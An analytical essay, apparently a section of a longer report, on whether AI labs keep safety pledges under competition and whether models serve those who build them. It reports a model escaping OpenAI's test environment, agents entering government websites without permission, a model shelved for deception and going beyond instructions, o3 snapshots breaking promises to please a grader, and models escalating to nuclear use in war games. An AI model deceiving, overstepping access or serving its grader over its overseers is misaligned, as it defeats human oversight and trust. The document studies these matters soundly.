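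Anthropic's promise to pause is only a rough test of this prediction, because its 2025 policy already had an exception for cases where rivals relaxed their safeguards. The company dropped the promise after about two and a half years, while OpenAI's framework, which had its own escape clause, was still in force. That fits the models, but two companies are a very small sample, and their pledges differed less than the two kinds in the example. Conditional pledges may also last longer because they require less of companies.

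Anthropic replaced its old pledge with two that can require little of it. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the model will not contribute to a catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is safe, it will match their precautions, delaying if necessary. Neither pledge applies when the race is close and one rival is careless, although close races are the most dangerous kind in Armstrong and colleagues' model of AI development.

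Anthropic has since tried to soften this. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. That commits Anthropic only to considering a pause, which it could do sincerely and still carry on. But it has shown some restraint without a binding pledge, later imposing the 14-day wait on itself and delaying pretraining of its next model.

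### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development, not only before release, for any model with "critical" abilities. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had such abilities in cyberattacks. It slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model's cyber abilities were critical. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra later that month, with stronger safeguards.

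This is the best evidence against the models' prediction, because OpenAI kept a promise that slowed its own training during a close race. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety when it paused frontier training after the escape it had disclosed in July. New knowledge helps explain the decision, since OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names that escape and the Astra tests as the two developments that made the work urgent. Tan's claim that a warning shot would not slow a race looks too strong here, although OpenAI slowed down only for weeks or months.

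In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without permission.

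Politics may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to delay its latest model. The company announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, when companies were already under pressure over misuse of their models (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In June, the Trump administration had already asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve customers one by one (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*).

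Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was also a smaller commercial sacrifice than it sounds, because OpenAI had other new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models, Sol and Luna, that same month, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Still, the company had expected GPT-6.1 to be much better at working without human help, the ability on which laboratories now compete hardest.

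An AI system that deceives its users damages its maker first. In Tan's model, that kind of loss still deters the leader, but a shared loss does not. A company could therefore race recklessly toward a shared catastrophe and still refuse to sell a product that lies to its customers. This makes GPT-6.1 Astra a weaker test of the models of the race than the August slowdown, which involved an AI system that could break into other people's computers and so endangered mainly outsiders.

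OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company also said its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage, and asked for rules that would apply to every laboratory. A company that wanted its rivals restrained would say this whether or not the delays had hurt it, so the pauses themselves are better evidence than its statements about them.

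### A weaker hacker and outside inspectors

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. But Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%, so the new model was still far better at hacking.

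This choice would not have hurt Moonshot much against its competitors, since most customers don't buy a model to attack computers. Moonshot also had a practical reason that developers of closed models lack. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use, so any protection has to be in the model from the start. Moonshot may also have made the decision because it feared new restrictions on open models.

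Embedded evaluators are the clearest case of companies adding a safeguard at about the same time. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. About a month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Those groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays.

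OpenAI may have been copying a competitor, which would support Amodei's idea of a race to the top. Both companies also had political reasons to act, because Amodei was asking for laws that would require such evaluators. Admitting a few evaluators barely slows a company down unless they find a problem, so the models don't imply that racing companies would refuse them.

METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, when METR began testing. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models. Haste may explain the gap, or OpenAI may have underestimated the danger a model can pose before its release.

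### Laws that bind every large developer

A law can require safety measures that a company would be afraid to promise alone, because its rivals must follow the same rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

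These laws grew partly out of the companies' voluntary policies, so a pledge can have lasting effects even if the company later drops it. Anthropic counts this influence on the laws as one of its old policy's successes. But the laws mostly require disclosure, and a company can disclose a weak framework. New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and fines them at most $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Delaying an important model by a month would probably cost far more.

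Making pledges enforceable could also lead companies to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the requirements of California and the European Union, and left the practices that go beyond the law in its separate, voluntary framework. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. This arrangement keeps the companies' most ambitious promises easy to change, though both may simply want clear paperwork.

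### Data that would settle the question

The most useful record for judging whether competition has reduced safety testing would list, for every major release over several years, when the company finished training the model, when inside and outside testers got access, how many hours they worked, and when the model came out. It would also show how close the nearest rival was at each release. Suppose a company tested for 60 days when its rival was six months behind and for 10 days when the rival was one month behind. If this pattern recurred, competition would be the likely cause. If testing time shrank steadily regardless of what rivals did, and fewer faults appeared after release, better methods would explain it. A sudden change after a government request or an accident would point to politics or new knowledge.

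The record should also cover internal use, since the model that escaped from OpenAI's test environment was not on sale. A company that tests for months before release may still let an untested model run its research. Embedded evaluators could collect these dates without revealing how the models work, and companies could publish them after a delay.

Once New York's law takes effect, researchers could also check whether developers just above its $500 million revenue threshold start testing for longer than those just below it. Very few companies will be near the threshold, though, so one unusual release could distort the result.

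## Whether an AI would serve the side that built it

A government or company that wins the race still needs its AI to follow its wishes. This may be hard even if AI never becomes the independent party that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it went beyond its instructions. Researchers have tested whose wishes current models follow when those wishes conflict, and how models behave when they lead one side in a simulated nuclear crisis. American courts have also ruled on what the military may do when a developer limits how its model is used.

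### Whom training teaches a model to please

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually another program, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. The model may learn to do the task as its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what will score well and produce that, a habit called reward-seeking. Both can lead to the same outputs, so the outputs don't show which one the model has learned.

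Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader or its users by giving it false beliefs about what each prefers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, they trained one copy of a model on thousands of fake memos, articles and style guides which said that OpenAI's grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then wrote code in the style its grader supposedly preferred, the model was following the grader.

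The documents had to describe both parties, because a model that has information about only one party's taste may infer that others share it. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leaders. When the model read that European law required a certain style, it inferred that the leaders must want to obey the law, and adopted the style.

The researchers then applied the method to four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that focused on capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and European law. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less.

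Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents said | Early snapshot | Late snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |
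| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

In both rows, the late snapshot mostly did what it thought the grader would reward. It looks more honest than the early snapshot in the second row, but there it was defying what it believed OpenAI's leaders wanted. Before it read any of the documents, it had broken the promise about 87% of the time.

These results come from short programming tasks and one training run of a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Training on fake documents may also change a model in unintended ways, although that would not easily explain why the same documents had a larger effect later in the run. Two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained separately give the method some support. Both had learned to cheat on coding tests and followed the grader more than the original models did. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33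 to 86 percentage points for one model, but only from 2 to 15 for the other.

Customers used a version of o3 with safety training, which may have weakened the habit. But Højmark and colleagues suspect that safety training can teach a reward-seeking model what its graders like to see without changing its goals. A more capable model might also notice that somebody had planted its beliefs, so a reassuring result from it would be weaker evidence.

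A reward-seeking AI would serve its owner well wherever the owner could judge its work, and it would have no loyalty to the other side. But its work would be hard to judge in war. Fearon says that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, so a general who asked such an AI whether one would succeed could grade the answer only on how convincing it sounded.

### Why the habit might spread

In December 2026, Van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. They predict that if the total amount of computing stays the same, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

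Training a model on more kinds of task weakens tricks that work on only one kind, but it doesn't weaken the strategy of working out what the grader will reward. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, split evenly among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 100 chances to earn a reward. If the same 1,000 attempts cover 100 kinds of task, the trick has only 10 chances. Working out what the grader will reward could earn a reward in all 1,000 attempts in either case.

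*Physics of RL*, an essay with a simpler model of the same process, adds that reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first. Only a fixed multiple of extra variety is needed to make up for each tenfold fall in its starting probability. But good habits may spread the same way. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes a "rich-get-richer" process in which training amplifies the traits a model already has. If a developer made honesty common before reinforcement learning began, training might then make it more common.

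The o3 results are consistent with the framework but don't test it, because they come from one run in which nobody varied the mix of tasks while holding the amount of computing constant. If the prediction is right, competition makes the problem worse, because companies want AI that can do any job and so have a commercial reason to train it on as many kinds of task as they can.

### AI models in command

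*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that several models tended to escalate simulated conflicts. The models were much weaker than today's, and the scenarios were simple.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer experiment at King's College London. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models met six times and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

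At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meant for military targets, in 95% of the games. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic strikes | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

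No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

The models also reasoned about striking first much as Fearon's declining power does. In every game between a rising state and a declining one, Payne found arguments for acting before the balance shifted. In another scenario, each side had intelligence that the other was about to launch. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn, the only time in the tournament that a model did so deliberately.

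GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline, and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of them. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. Payne suspects that the model had learned to avoid escalation in training, and that the prospect of certain defeat overrode this.

### What the prompts and rules contributed

Much of this aggression came from the way Payne set up the games. In the scenario where Gemini started a nuclear war, the prompt included the words "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". A player in Schelling's game should attack if it is sure its rival will, so Gemini may only have drawn the conclusion the prompt implied. In the games about rising and declining states, Claude justified acting at once by citing the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again. Those games show that models can follow the logic of preventive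 war, but they are weak evidence that models would bring it up themselves.

The rules also rewarded aggression. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and the most serious nuclear threats counted in full only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. Human players who wanted to win might also have learned to act aggressively.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on LessWrong, criticizes another rule. Once a player reached the nuclear part of the scale, each action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more severe, but could never become milder. These accidents happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out wars. Those two were GPT-5.2's only all-out wars, and it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded campaign of tactical nuclear strikes in the other.

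According to the essay, even the most aggressive model took actions at or above the level of tactical nuclear use at most 11% of the time. The 95% figure is higher because it counts whole games rather than single choices. A game lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made about 32 choices. If each choice had a 9% chance of being nuclear use, about 95% of games would include it at least once.

*AI models chose nuclear strikes in 95% of simulated war games* (2026) reports Payne as saying that the models knew, so far as a model can know anything, that they were playing games. That may have made them more willing to use nuclear weapons, as people are in a video game. But a model might also behave better when it thinks somebody is judging its character, so it is unclear whether the games overstate or understate how willing the models would be to use nuclear weapons in a real war.

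Small changes in a question can affect a model's advice as much as the stakes do. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A government could hardly describe a model as loyal or disloyal if its advice on nuclear war depended on the language of the question.

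Models have also been too cautious. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a war game about Taiwan, AI advisers to the American side were more cautious than human ones. China invaded when it faced the AI team and backed down when it faced the more aggressive humans. This was a single exercise, but it shows that a cautious adviser doesn't guarantee peace.

None of the models in Payne's games betrayed the state it led, and each led both states, in separate games, with much the same style. Copies of Claude fought each other as readily as they fought other models, and one lost within seven turns. This is only weak evidence against the fear that copies would conspire, because the models were playing parts Payne had written. But the games do suggest that a country that stole a rival's model could get the same service from it as the country that built it.

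The immediate danger is bad advice. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that militaries already use models to help people make decisions. Real crises often come with deadlines, and the people consulting a model will be as frightened as Payne's prompts sounded. Newer models have replaced all three he tested and may reason better, but a model that reasons well from a false warning can still lead people to strike first.

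### Who commands a model with rules of its own

GPT-5.2's restraint, if it came from training, was a developer's preference that made the model's imaginary country lose every game without a deadline. The Pentagon has a similar worry about the models it uses. It had used Claude since 2024 under contracts that barred what Anthropic called lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. After Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, he gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026, to accept such a term. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused the day before the deadline, and that on March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, meaning a product that could endanger military systems. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

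Hegseth used two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so two courts considered the dispute. In August a federal court in California ruled for the company, finding in its *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The judge pointed out that officials had kept negotiating a contract after the designation and were discussing using a newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work, which they would not have done if they truly feared that the company would poison its software.

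On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for seeing Claude as a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a risk.

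The government's supporters say that soldiers must know their tools will work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But he argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system leaves commanders unsure what they can do with it. This argument applies even to a well-meaning company, which could disagree with a commander about what counts as an autonomous weapon when there is no time to ask a court.

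Anthropic's lawyer replied that the Pentagon can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs. He said the label normally applies to companies from adversary countries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because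 it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018.

The Pentagon's worry about reliability is reasonable, but its argument that Anthropic could influence how its model behaves applies to every developer, including those that accept "any lawful use". Signing a contract doesn't remove that ability. The government can answer that only Anthropic insisted on limits, but Anthropic wrote them into a contract, where the Pentagon could read them, and a company that meant to sabotage the military would have signed whatever it was offered.

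The ruling also makes it harder to reassure rivals. Patell and Guest suggested training American models to refuse to attack another state's sovereignty, so that China would have less reason to strike early. A refusal built into the model would give its developer even more influence over what the military could do than Anthropic's contract terms did, so a future defense secretary could call it a supply-chain risk too.

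Both sides in the case assume that a model follows its developer's wishes. Højmark and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, at least for models without safety training. If a much more capable model prioritized its grader over its developer, Anthropic's limits would protect the public less than the company hopes, and a contract allowing any lawful use would give the Pentagon less control than it expects.

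### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could use Højmark and colleagues' method to test the Pentagon's fear. They would teach one copy of a finished model that its developer wanted one thing and its government customer another, teach a second copy the reverse, and include the grader as a third party. They would need to repeat this on safety-trained models from several companies, with tasks that take days. A laboratory could test the December framework by training copies of one model with the same amount of computing, some on a few kinds of task and some on many, and seeing which copies became more reward-seeking.

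Humans should play Payne's games under the same rules, for comparison with the models. The games should also include accidents that make some actions milder and concessions that sometimes benefit the side making them, and the same scenario should run with and without a deadline. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* already repeats each run, shuffles the order of the answers and changes the framing of otherwise identical scenarios. If a model's advice stayed the same through all these changes, that would at least show a settled tendency.

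Good behavior in tests is hard to interpret. An evaluator who ran 300 independent trials without one betrayal could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, but only if the model behaved the same way outside the trials. Developers' published risk assessments of their own models also depend heavily on how the models behave in tests. Tools that read a model's aims from its internal workings would help more, but nobody can yet do that reliably.

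The full appeals court can decide what the law allows, but it can't determine how much influence a developer keeps over a model after delivering it. Outside engineers could find out by checking whether the developer can still update the model, monitor its use or switch it off. If the developer could do none of these, the Pentagon would need to worry only about what training had put into the model.
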